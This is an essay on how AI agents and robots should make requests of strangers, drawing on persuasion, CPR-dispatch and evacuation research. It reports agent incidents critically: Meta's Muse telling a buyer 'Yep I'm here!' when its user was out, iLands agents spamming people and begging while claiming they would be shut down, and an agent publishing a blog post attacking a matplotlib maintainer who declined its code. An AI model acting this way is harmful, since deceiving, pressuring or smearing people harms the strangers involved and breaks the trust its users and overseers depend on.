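*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. People chatted by text with the model or a canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The average donation was 6.6 pence higher after a chat with a canvasser than after a chat about something neutral, and 21.3 pence higher after a chat with the AI. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

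This result is a better guide to long written exchanges, such as the one with the surveyor, than to a robot in a corridor. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, far longer than a lift stays open. People had chosen to take part in a paid study, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. When the researchers gave them another bonus to divide about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either kind of conversation.

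The same team's experiments on political opinions suggest that the AI's advantage comes from writing more and replying faster. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

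An agent can pressure someone even when it is polite. If a surveyor declines to send his report and receives six courteous paragraphs on why he should reconsider, he has to read them, find the weak points and write back, while the agent can produce six more in seconds. He needs a limit on how often the agent may ask and how much it may write after he has said no, because a rule against rudeness would not protect him from this.

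### An escalation ladder

Escalation means any increase in pressure after a person does not follow an instruction, including a polite repetition. The agent should have a short list of permitted steps, use only those that fit the situation, and take each at most once.

1. Clarify. If she may not have heard or understood, the agent repeats the request more plainly.
2. Give the reason. This takes one sentence, and the agent needs it only if she hasn't heard the reason or asks for more detail.
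3. Offer an alternative that asks less of her. The robot might say, "Could you send the lift back down when you get out?" The voice agent might offer to have the diner call tomorrow.
4. Fetch a human. The matter must be worth somebody's time, and the person must be able to solve the problem, for example a porter who can carry the medicines upstairs.
5. Withdraw. The agent says that it is leaving the matter there, and does so.

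When a person explicitly refuses, the agent should normally go straight to the last step. If it can add a relevant fact the person hasn't heard, it may ask once more, unless it has already promised to accept their answer. A robot that has said "If you'd rather stay, I'll wait" must wait, whatever it is carrying. If the hospital wants the robot to be able to ask twice, it has to leave that sentence out of the first request.

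Fetching a human can easily become a threat. A robot that needs the lift can tell a visitor "I'll ask a porter to take this up the stairs", which lets her know that it has another solution, whereas "I'll have to call someone about you" implies that she is in trouble. The porter should also be free to decide that she can keep the lift. When an agent is booking a restaurant on someone's behalf, the human it turns to is usually that user, who can phone the restaurant himself if the booking matters enough to him.

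The steps are slightly different when the agent has the authority to give a command. If the hospital has reserved the lift and told the robot to enforce the reservation, the visitor's refusal doesn't cancel it. The robot can repeat the rule once, say who made it and call a member of staff. It still shouldn't try to remove or punish her, because authority to announce a rule doesn't include authority to use force.

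The robot has to withdraw completely. It moves away from the doors so that they can close, and it doesn't sigh, droop or play a sad noise. The hospital must also make sure that a second robot doesn't arrive at the same lift a minute later with the same request.

### Pressure that the agent may not use

An agent should not escalate to threats, false urgency, guilt or blocking someone's way, although some of these methods work. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites findings that people comply more when a robot uses coercive language than when it offers a reward, and more when its language is emotional than when it is logical. A developer who trains an agent only to increase compliance should therefore expect it to learn these methods.

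A robot that tells a visitor a load may shift is warning her, but saying "I'll report you to the ward" is a threat, because the robot itself would cause the harm to change her mind.

False urgency covers invented deadlines and any claim that something is essential when it isn't, such as the last prod in the radar experiment. It is likely to come up in the surveyor's case. If the insurer needs the report by the end of the month and the agent asks the surveyor for it by Friday, the agent must say that Friday is only its user's preference.

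Guilt is harder to separate from an honest reason, since a patient's need for blood will weigh on anyone who hears about it. The agent can state the need by saying "The blood is for an operation this afternoon." It shouldn't say "Someone could die because you wouldn't wait two minutes," because that blames her for a delay the hospital could have planned for.

The agent must not invent feelings of its own either. The World Economic Forum (2018) described an experiment in which people had to decide whether to switch off a Nao robot. When the robot begged them not to and said it was scared, they took about three times as long to decide, and 13 of them left it on. Haring and colleagues suggest that where compliance is undesirable, reminding people that a robot has no feelings to hurt may help. A hospital robot could say so to a visitor who apologises for refusing.

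An agent makes a refusal useless when it blocks the person's way, as a robot does by sitting in a lift doorway until the visitor gives in. A phone agent does something similar when it calls back from another number or stays on the line after the person has said goodbye.

### Fifteen more people at the lift

A second request may not be worth making even when it is permitted. Suppose a robot asks 100 people to let it have the lift and 60 agree at once, a rate within the range that Babel and colleagues found in their video experiment. The robot then asks the other 40 again, adding how soon the ward needs its load, and 15 of them agree. The second request therefore has a 15/40, or 0.375, probability of success with each person.

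Let pressing someone cost 2 units in time and irritation, whether or not she gives way, and let V be the value of getting this lift instead of the next one. The expected gain from pressing one person is

0.375V − 2.

| Load | V | Gain per person pressed | Gain over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 100 | 37.5 − 2 = 35.5 | 1,420 |
| Linen | 1 | 0.375 − 2 = −1.625 | −65 |

Pressing is worthwhile only if V is above about 5.3, so there is a case for the robot carrying blood to ask again, but the robot carrying linen should wait. If the hospital measured only compliance, it would miss this difference, because pressing raises the compliance rate from 60 to 75 per cent with either load.

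The figures are invented, and the result is only as accurate as the estimate of V. V is the patient's loss if the blood arrives one lift later, not the blood's full value to her, which may be 100 units. If her operation is tomorrow, V may be close to zero, and the robot should wait for the next lift even when it is carrying blood.

The formula also leaves out the imposition on the people who give way. If stepping out costs each of them c units, the gain becomes

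0.375(V − c) − 2.

The 15 people who gave way under pressure had first chosen to stay, so their c is probably higher than average. For linen, pressure was already not worth it, and including c strengthens the case against it. For blood, including c rarely changes the answer, but it would for a visitor whose father may die before the next lift arrives.

A more basic limitation is that the sum can't give the robot standing it doesn't have. It compares benefits and costs but leaves out who is entitled to decide. If it could create a right to the lift, a courier company that stood to lose a £10,000 contract would have a stronger claim on the visitor than a ward that needed clean sheets. She would also be obliged because of a number the company chose and she never saw. A high V gives the robot a better reason to offer her, but she can still decline.

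Some methods that the agent must not use would also score well in this calculation. Suppose a threat made 30 of the 40 people give way, and we subtracted 10 units for each threat. For blood, the gain would be 0.75 × 100 − 10 = 65, above the 35.5 from asking politely. Designers should therefore first settle what the robot is entitled to say and rule out the forbidden methods. The calculation can then help them decide whether a permitted second request is worth making.

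If the hospital believes that visitors should not be able to refuse a lift to a robot carrying blood, it would do better to reserve a lift, put up a sign and openly give the robot the authority than to program the robot to insist. The hospital then has to defend the rule to the people who can no longer use that lift.

### When a bystander says "stop"

In Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter prodded participants to continue when they tried to stop. An agent should instead end what it is doing when a bystander says "stop". A new fact might justify a second request after a "no", but not after a "stop". The agent may then only warn the person of danger.

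A bystander can't cancel or change a delivery robot's job by telling it to stop, but she has a say in what it does to her. If she tells it to stop talking to her, following her or asking for her details, it should comply without asking why. If she tells it to stop filming but it needs its cameras to steer, it should explain this, move away and tell her whom to contact about the recording.

If someone says "stop" and may mean the robot's movement, the robot should halt at once, whoever the speaker is. A needless halt delays it by a few seconds, but if it ignores a real warning, it could run over someone's foot. Once the way is clear, it can continue or take another route. Some teenagers will shout at the robot just to make it halt. The robot can report these delays to its operator, which is better than making it harder for everyone else to stop the robot.

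Sometimes one person says "stop" for another, as when a nurse sends a robot away from a confused patient. The robot should obey her, but if the patient says he wants it to stay, it should let the staff decide. Objecting doesn't give a passer-by the right to stop a robot from helping somebody else.

A "stop" should also last longer than the conversation. On the phone this is simple, because the company can block the restaurant's number for all its agents. The block should hold even if the diner tells his agent to try again, so the agent must be able to refuse that order. Robots in a building might have to store a visitor's face to recognise her later, and she would probably object to that more than to a second request. The hospital can instead record the place and time of her refusal, and keep its robots from asking anyone for that lift for the next ten minutes.

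## Giving orders in an emergency

The hospital robot's full request for the lift takes about 11 seconds, which is fine when the worst outcome is a late delivery. That is too long when a man's heart has stopped, and the person listening may be too frightened to take in four sentences. In Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness, people stop softening their requests when speed matters enough, and nobody takes offence.

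Mistakes are also more dangerous in an emergency. A robot that wrongly sends a visitor to the next lift delays her by two minutes, but a wrong direction in a fire can kill her, and a short command gives her little to check it against. Urgency alone doesn't give the agent authority over anyone, whatever one thinks of Estlund's flight attendant. But a shouted "Get out!" can be a warning phrased as a command, and an agent needs to know when it may phrase a warning that way.

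### "We're going to do CPR"

When someone calls an ambulance because a person's heart has stopped, the dispatcher tries to get the caller to start CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation), which mainly means pressing hard and fast on the chest. *'We're going to do CPR'* (Riou and colleagues, 2018) analysed 424 of these calls to see whether the dispatcher's wording affected whether the caller agreed to do it. In every case the dispatcher had recognised the cardiac arrest and the caller was with the patient.

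| What the dispatcher talked about | Example | Callers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen | "We are going to do CPR" | 97% |
| What is necessary | "We need to do CPR" | 84% |
| What the caller wants | "Do you want to do CPR?" | 43% |

The most successful wording describes what the caller and the person instructing her are about to do, rather than ordering her to do it, so she can begin. Asking whether she will do it makes a frightened person consider whether she is willing, and probably suggests to her that many people say no.

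The dispatchers chose their own words and may have been more likely to ask "do you want to" when they heard reluctance, so the figures don't prove that the wording caused the difference. But the gap is 54 percentage points and changing the words takes no extra effort, so the finding is worth acting on.

These callers had asked for help, which makes them more like users than bystanders, and they knew who was speaking and why. A passer-by in a station wouldn't know this if a robot came up and said "We're going to do CPR", so we shouldn't expect 97 per cent of passers-by to agree. The robot would first have to say that a man has collapsed and isn't breathing.

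Sixty-six callers declined at first, and dispatchers persuaded 25 of them by trying several more times. An agent shouldn't press anyone like this over a lift, but here the patient may die if the dispatcher gives up. Even so, dispatchers accept some refusals. A call-taker interviewed for *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* said of callers who refuse, "we can't force them", and described a man who seemed to want a very ill woman in her nineties to die peacefully.

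Other callers are willing to follow instructions but can't. *Performance review of regional emergency medical service pre‐arrival cardiopulmonary resuscitation* lists why dispatchers couldn't give instructions in 113 of 481 cases where they had recognised the need for CPR. Callers rejected the instructions in 31 cases. In another 26, they couldn't move the patient onto a hard, flat surface, had physical limitations or had difficulty reaching the patient. Firmer wording wouldn't have helped those 26, so an agent should have an easier task ready for callers like them, such as opening the front door for the ambulance crew.

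Fear seems to be less of an obstacle. *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* examined 655 Danish calls. Once the dispatcher had recognised the cardiac arrest, chest compressions began in 77 per cent of cases with an emotionally stressed caller and 74 per cent of the others. Language matters more, as a language barrier delayed the start of CPR by 44 seconds, according to the review *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*. An agent that can switch languages immediately could do better than a dispatcher who has to find an interpreter.

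### A machine that already gives orders

Public defibrillators hang on the walls of stations and gyms, and for years they have played spoken orders to strangers who switch them on and to anyone nearby. The wording varies by model, but typical prompts are "Apply pads to patient's bare chest", "Do not touch the patient" and "Stand clear". The person who fetches the defibrillator didn't choose the model or agree to any terms, and the others kneeling around the patient didn't fetch it.

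An automated external defibrillator bases its orders on good evidence. Its pads measure the heart's electrical rhythm, which nobody can see by looking at the patient, and it advises a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock might correct. Each prompt gives one simple instruction. The device leaves people to check what it can't measure, such as whether somebody is still holding the patient's hand. The common semi-automatic type therefore tells everyone to stand clear, and the rescuer looks round before pressing the button. After a warning, fully automatic models give the shock without anyone pressing a button, so safety depends more on everyone obeying the warning.

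### Urging people to leave

A robot can also convey urgency through its manner. Moshkina (2012), in *Improving Request Compliance through Robot Affect*, had the small humanoid robot Nao show 48 volunteers round a mock explosion site. Partway through, the lights went out. The robot said the structure was unsafe and that "we need to evacuate immediately", then turned and said "Please proceed to the exit". It stayed calm with one group of volunteers. With a second group it acted nervous, speaking faster in a higher voice and moving its hands restlessly. With a third group it also crouched and covered its face.

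After being told to go to the exit, volunteers took an average of 6.7 seconds to reach a mark on the floor with the calm robot, 5.4 with the nervous one and 4.0 with the one that also cowered. The groups were small, and the overall difference among the three fell just short of statistical significance. But the trend towards faster responses was significant, as was the difference between the calm robot and the other two combined.

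None of the calm group moved when the robot said "we need to evacuate immediately". Even with the frightened robots, only 8 of 27 people took a few steps at that point, and most of those then asked the robot what to do. Ambulance dispatchers used "we need to" successfully, but they went on to tell callers exactly what to do. An evacuation message should therefore start with the specific action people need to take.

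A robot that cowers is pretending to be afraid, which an agent shouldn't do even to save 2.7 seconds. It can speak faster and louder instead.

*Nudging or Waiting?* (Hu, Ryu and colleagues, 2023) studied people who have a reason to delay. Twenty participants had three minutes to escape from a smoke-filled school in a computer simulation, and earned money for items they picked up on the way if they got out in time. One robot headed for the exit immediately, while another stayed with the participant until she was ready to leave. The robot that left immediately worked better in the first round, but there was no clear difference in the second. In the first round, 10 per cent of participants escaped in time, compared with 85 per cent in the second. Most bystanders are like first-round participants, because they have never had to escape from that building before.

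### Following a robot that has just got lost

People may also follow a robot that is a poor guide. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had 26 people follow a robot to a meeting room. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. It guided half the participants well and the other half badly, for instance by entering the wrong room and driving in circles.

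Nobody had told the participants to expect an emergency. While the participants were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had used to enter. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it fail.

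The researchers then tried to make the robot less convincing for 16 more volunteers. In one version, an experimenter said the robot had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. Twenty-six of the 37 were in the main experiment, so 11 of the 16 followed the robot even in these versions.

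Following the robot was more reasonable than it sounds, because the familiar way out led through smoke. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, report that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism and that few noticed the exit sign. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers thought participants might have known they were safe, been polite, or believed they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. The results are good evidence that people may overlook a robot's recent failures, but we can't infer from them how many would follow it in a real fire.

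Experiments on computers have produced very different results. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people find their way out of a virtual maze, and self-reported trust fell by 53 per cent when the robot guided them badly. Nayyar and Wagner (2019), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, tested 480 people in a virtual office. One robot led them towards an exit, or several stood along the route and pointed. These are the shares who followed:

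| Situation | Robot leads | Robots point |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 12% | 3% |

The Georgia Tech volunteers had no crowd to follow, which may partly explain why they all followed the robot. The robot's physical presence may also have mattered. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people working with real robots based their trust partly on sharing a room with them, while people in the virtual version based it on how reliable the robots' alerts were. That would explain why mistakes damage trust more on a screen.

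Later work has not settled the question. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, ran a physical evacuation with 14 people, but used it to predict how evacuees move. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, describe a virtual-reality test that deals with one doubt about the 2016 experiment, which is that people may have followed the robot because they thought the experiment required it. In this test, that can't be the reason, because the robot tells participants that they may leave it and use any exit they like. It later makes two navigation errors and, when a gunman attacks, tries to lead them towards a distant exit near the gunman.

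A robot can regain some followers by giving a reason. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested the hardest case in the table, in which the robot had made a mistake and a crowd was running the other way. Without a message, 12 per cent of people followed the robot. When it asked "Would you like to follow me?", 22 per cent did, and when it added "because I am a robot", 25 per cent did, but neither was a significant improvement on silence. The figure was 32 per cent when the reason was "because I am an emergency robot" and 44 per cent when it was "because I know the closest exit".

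In the simulation, the most persuasive reason nearly quadrupled the share of people who followed the robot, although its exit was as far away as the crowd's. A five-sentence explanation was no more persuasive than a short one and added 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. An agent should give one short reason and make sure it's true, because people in a hurry won't be able to check.

### How sure the agent needs to be

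Suppose firmer wording gets n more people to follow an instruction. Let p be the probability that the instruction is right, B what each person gains if it is, and C what each person loses if it isn't. The firmer wording is worth

n × [pB − (1 − p)C].

This is positive only when p is greater than C / (B + C). The wording changes n but not the part in brackets, so more persuasive wording makes a good instruction more useful and a bad one more harmful.

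The required certainty varies enormously from one instruction to another, even in the same fire. The values here are invented.

| Instruction | B | C | Probability of being right must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave the shop" | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| "Leave by the back door" | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| "You can go back in" | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Even an unreliable smoke detector can justify telling people to leave, because a needless evacuation only makes them wait outside for a few minutes. Telling them which door to use is riskier, because it might lead them into the smoke. A wrong all-clear may kill people, and a correct one only saves them a few minutes. Wagner recalls in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that announcements at the World Trade Center in 2001 told people to return to their desks.

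The first threshold is too low in practice because it ignores how false alarms affect people's response to later alarms. Many people already do nothing when an alarm goes off, and each needless evacuation gives them another reason to stay where they are.

### Five conditions for a command

An agent should use the form of a command in an emergency only if all of these conditions hold.

1. **The danger is serious and near.** Somebody could die or suffer serious injury within minutes. Blood for tomorrow's operation doesn't qualify.
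2. **The agent has a reliable reading of the danger.** The reading must be current and good enough for this particular instruction. Like the robot with the stale map, the agent can't rely on being right on average, even if that would pass Raz's test.
3. **No human is better placed to give the instruction.** If a trained person is there and people can hear her, the agent gives her the facts and lets her speak. It doesn't delay a warning while it looks for someone.
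4. **The person can do the act safely.** An agent can tell a customer to walk out of an open door, but not to go and look for the fire.
5. **The agent states the limit of what it knows.** It says what it can't see, so that people know when to trust their own eyes instead.

If any condition fails, the agent can still give information, such as "The smoke alarm in the paint aisle has gone off."

These conditions justify the wording but don't create an obligation to obey.

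Wagner wants evacuation robots to act as authority figures, with beacon lights and forceful gestures. He also argues that no robot is better than one that may increase the risk to evacuees. Avoiding that risk should take priority, because a commanding manner could also make people follow a robot that is lost.

### A smoke alarm in a shop

At 7:40 one evening, a smoke detector goes off above the paint aisle of a hardware shop. Eleven customers are inside, and Dana, the manager, is in the stockroom. The shop's AI agent controls the loudspeakers and a small robot that fetches goods. It can read the smoke detectors, but its only camera covers the front doors, so it can't see the rest of the building. The doors are open and clear of smoke.

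Smoke near paint is a serious danger, the reading is seconds old, nobody else is speaking, and the customers can walk out of the front doors. The agent alerts Dana and announces:

> "A smoke alarm has gone off. Leave now by the front doors. I'm the shop's AI, and I can't see where the smoke is. If there's smoke ahead of you, use another exit."

The message takes about 12 seconds, but customers hear what to do in the first three or four. The disclosure comes afterwards so that it doesn't delay anyone. If the camera fails, the agent leaves out "by the front doors". It repeats the message in other languages customers are likely to speak, and parks the robot away from the aisles and exits.

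If smoke reaches the front doors, the agent must correct itself immediately:

> "Change of route. There's smoke at the front doors. Turn back and use another exit."

It doesn't recommend the back door, because it can't see whether that way is clear.

One man stays at the till to pay. The agent tells him, "Leave the paint and go out now." If he refuses, it can add that the detector is still detecting smoke, and then it tells Dana where he is. The general announcement continues, and the robot doesn't push him or block his way. When another customer says somebody is in the toilets, the agent tells Dana and the fire service and doesn't send a customer to look.

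When Dana reaches the shop floor, the agent tells her what it knows:

> "The paint-aisle detector went off at 7:40. Nine customers have left by the front. One is at the till, and someone may be in the toilets, where I can't see. You're in charge now."

The agent then announces that Dana, the manager, is taking over, and stops giving instructions of its own. If she sends people towards a door where it has detected smoke, it warns her at once. It contradicts her over the loudspeakers only if she can't hear it and people are walking into danger. When the firefighters arrive, they take over from her, and the agent gives them the same facts.

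Suppose the detector had reacted to dust from a saw. The agent shouldn't work this out for itself and invite everyone back, because a mistaken all-clear could be fatal. Dana or the fire service must check the building and decide. Then the agent can say:

> "It was a false alarm. Dana has checked the building, and dust set off the detector. The shop apologises for sending you out. You can come back in if you'd like."

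The apology comes from the shop because the agent shouldn't claim to feel sorry. Some customers will already have gone home, so the shop should also put a notice on the door. If dust keeps setting off the detector, the shop should move it or replace it with a more suitable one. Customers who have left for three false alarms may not leave the fourth time, however firmly the agent tells them to.

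## Agents that message, commission and pay strangers

A written request puts less pressure on a stranger than a spoken one. The customers in the hardware shop have a few seconds to decide whether to believe the loudspeaker, while the surveyor who gets an email about an old report can leave it until after lunch, look up the woman who wants the report, or delete the message. Written requests are also far easier to send, and agents have sent strangers a lot of them since late 2025.

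### How writing changes a request

An email agent can write to a thousand people within minutes. A hospital robot, by contrast, has to interrupt its round to ask one visitor for help with the lift, and a voice agent ties up a phone line for as long as it keeps a worker talking. People who write their own letters have a good reason to send few, because each one takes at least as long to write as to read. An agent removes that reason, because its user can type one line and send messages that take many other people time to read.

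Written messages also often go out under the user's name. If the agent uses her email account or marketplace profile, the surveyor can't tell whether she wrote the message herself, approved a draft, or only told the agent to "sort out my claim". He might answer differently if he knew, because someone who picked him out and wrote to him probably deserves a few minutes of his time, while a message that software sent to every surveyor in the county may not.

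The agent can't see its reader either. A robot at a lift might notice that someone is on crutches, but an agent whose email goes unanswered can't tell whether the recipient is refusing, has a full inbox or is dealing with a death in the family. It also can't adjust the message while the person reads it, so the agent and its user have to decide more before sending it.

### A buyer waits for a seller who isn't home

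In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that acts across its user's apps. Late that month Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and put Muse in charge of the sale as an experiment (Associated Press, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, 2026). Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. Robb said Muse did all this without his knowledge (Sataua, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, 2026).

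Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, gives a timeline from Muse's message to Robb about what had happened. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged several times. At 9:27 Muse answered "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent an apology from Robb's account and offered to try again another day.

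The buyer, unlike Robb, hadn't chosen to use Muse. He waited about 23 minutes for a man who wasn't there, including 11 minutes after Muse told him the man was there. Even so, the press treated this mainly as a story about Robb's privacy.

David Singleton of the Muse team first replied that, in similar reports, Meta had consistently found that Muse was following instructions and had asked for permission. Robb said Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer turned up. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had supplied the address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He later learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb said Meta planned to make the permission prompt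 clearer.

Both accounts could be true. Robb had allowed Muse to send replies but hadn't approved this visit. A clearer prompt would help the next seller more than the next buyer, because Robb's permission couldn't make "Yep I'm here!" true. Muse should have said that only if it knew where he was. Before the buyer set off, it could have written, "I'm Matt's AI agent. He hasn't confirmed tonight yet, so please don't travel until I tell you he has."

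### Forty emails in a week

Muse misled one person about a keyboard. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes many agents looking for money at once. On the platform iLands, people set up agents that offer services to strangers. The agents can spend their earnings on tokens, the units of text a language model processes, which somebody has to pay for. By mid-September 2026, the agents were writing to journalists, lawyers and academics. One offered to check an article's facts for $20, and another had found small problems in obscure, out-of-print maps.

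Ernie Smith, the freelance writer behind Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), received more than a dozen such pitches in three days. The first corrected a poem on his website, then advertised research at about $25 a time, which is work he does for a living. Jeff Sebo, a New York University academic who writes about AI consciousness, counted roughly 40 emails in a week, some less than half an hour apart. At two minutes each, they would have taken him 80 minutes.

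Smith asked the founder, Kaixin Tang, for comment but had received no answer when he published. Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. He added that the burden on recipients was just as real. iLands added a link to unsubscribe from all its agents' emails, and Tang said the company was still reviewing rate limits, stop-contact controls and ways to prevent several agents from contacting the same person.

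The last of these is probably the most important. Even if every agent follows a strict rule to write to any stranger only once, forty agents can still send Sebo forty emails. Each agent sees only its own polite message, so only the company that runs them all can see how many emails he gets. The company is responsible for preventing this even if nobody planned it.

Some of the pitches appealed to pity. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reports that agents asked for $20, said they would be shut down without it, and sometimes pretended to be children. Pretending to be a child is a lie. The shutdown claim is harder to judge, because an agent may really stop when its tokens run out. But whoever set up the agent could keep it running by paying the $20, so the owner has chosen to pass the emergency on to a stranger.

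Disclosing that the sender is an AI doesn't solve the problem. Smith's first correspondent signed itself Leo Ashford but also called itself an AI agent. Another agent, called Kudzu, put "(automated)" in its subject line. *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) quotes its long email, which said that its creator had told it to earn money and that it had failed. The email linked to the agent's blog post, which said that the creator had spent $147.17 on computing and that the agent had earned nothing. Kudzu seems to have been candid about what it was, but it still had no good reason to write. An instruction as open as "earn money" leaves the agent to decide whom to contact, and the user may never find out whom it chose.

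Other emails rely more on the sender's name. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes a pitch for a five-page *Dungeons & Dragons* adventure from "Valdris", presented as a game designer. A personal name invites the courtesy that people extend to one another, which is useful to an agent that wants a favour.

### A thank-you note and an attack

An agent can impose on a stranger without asking for anything. The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, a public experiment in which several language models get computers, email accounts and a shared goal. Late in 2025, its agents sent about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up information. Many of the addresses were also made up, so not all of the emails reached someone.

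On Christmas Day, an agent whose goal was to do random acts of kindness emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. The agent had found his address in the record of a public code change. Pike was furious and said so publicly. In response, Sage told its agents not to send unsolicited emails.

The note didn't contain any instructions for Pike and took seconds to read. But no person had thought of him and decided to thank him, and an address left in a code archive isn't an invitation to write. Sage could have given its new instruction a month earlier, after the first 300 emails.

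A worse case followed in February 2026, when an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because the project had set the task aside for human contributors. The agent then searched his past work and published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice and guessed at his motives. It later published an apology.

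An agent that offers code to volunteers is asking for their time, and Shambaugh had refused. The agent then escalated in a way that a robot at a lift can't, by attacking his reputation on a blog where anyone who searched for his name could find it. An apology on the same blog doesn't reach everyone who read the accusation.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator denied ordering the attack and said they hadn't read the post before it went up. But in the agent's personality file, they had told it to have strong opinions and not to stand down. People who write such instructions probably picture an assistant that argues with them about code, but this agent also followed them when dealing with a volunteer who had said no.

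### Paying people to do what software can't

An agent with a payment card can also hire someone. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, examines agents that hire people, or "taskers", through labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. A newer site, RentAHuman, exists for this purpose, and its jobs have included taking a photograph, tasting a food product and going to a meeting. In one, an agent asked for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona at 19:30 on 13 February 2026 and hand him a cold Pepsi. It isn't clear how many of these jobs are serious. Krook calls the platform opaque and notes that some users consider it a scam.

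Unlike the surveyor, a tasker has chosen to deal with an agent and agreed to do a task for payment. Once he accepts, the agent can tell him which door to go to. But, like the passer-by who guides a robot round the scaffolding, he has agreed only to that task, and he may know very little about what it is for.

Suppose the woman with the insurance claim has her agent pay a man £15 to photograph her roof from the street. The instructions give a house number and the angle of the shot. Somebody who wanted to know when the house was empty could send the same instructions. The agent should tell him that the owner wants the pictures for her insurer, and give him a way to check, such as ringing her from the pavement. If he has doubts and leaves, the agent should still pay him for his time and not mark him down, so that he has no financial reason to avoid asking questions.

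Krook worries most about who is responsible when such a job turns out to have served a crime. The tasker may not have known. The agent can't have criminal intent, because the law treats it as software. The user may have asked for something lawful, and the developer may not have been able to predict what the agent would do. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for cases where a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. The gap widens when agents hire through other agents, because each participant sees only a small part of the plan.

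Krook would make users and taskers strictly liable (liable without proof of intent) where a risk is common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for public harm. Krook also considers punishing the agent itself but finds the idea unsatisfying.

Strict liability is more appropriate for users than for taskers. The user started the agent, can read its messages and can switch it off, while the tasker with the camera sees only a house number and a £15 fee. The threat of liability might make him ask more questions, but asking protects him only if the agent answers truthfully. A simpler option, which needs no new law, is for the platform to refuse to post a job until a named person has accepted responsibility for it, and to keep a record of what that person approved.

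Hired workers also deal with bystanders. The photographer may ask a neighbour to move her van out of the shot. She hasn't agreed to anything and isn't being paid any of the £15, so he needs to be able to tell her who he is working for.

### What users' complaints leave out

We know about these cases because the strangers involved, or in Robb's case the user, had an audience. The cases don't show how often agents treat strangers badly, and research on agents' failures has mostly relied on accounts from people other than those strangers. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight communities on the discussion site Reddit, dated from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to find cases where an agent had departed from its user's expectations, checked a sample by hand, and sorted 6,623 failures into 23 categories.

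None of the 23 categories is about how the agent treated other people. The group called "social norm violation" covers flattery, overconfidence and other bad manners towards the user. The nearest categories are taking consequential actions without asking, at 4.2 per cent of failures, and exposing information, at 2.5 per cent. A couple of the quoted complaints do involve outsiders. One agent gave out customers' names and reservation times, and another marked support tickets as resolved before the customers had confirmed that anything was fixed.

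These small percentages don't show that agents rarely cause problems for strangers. Many of the posts came from communities for programmers, whose agents mostly deal with files. The definition of failure matters more, because if an agent emails 1,000 people and ten of them help, its user has succeeded and has no failure to report. The other 990 are unlikely to post about the email in a forum for the product's users.

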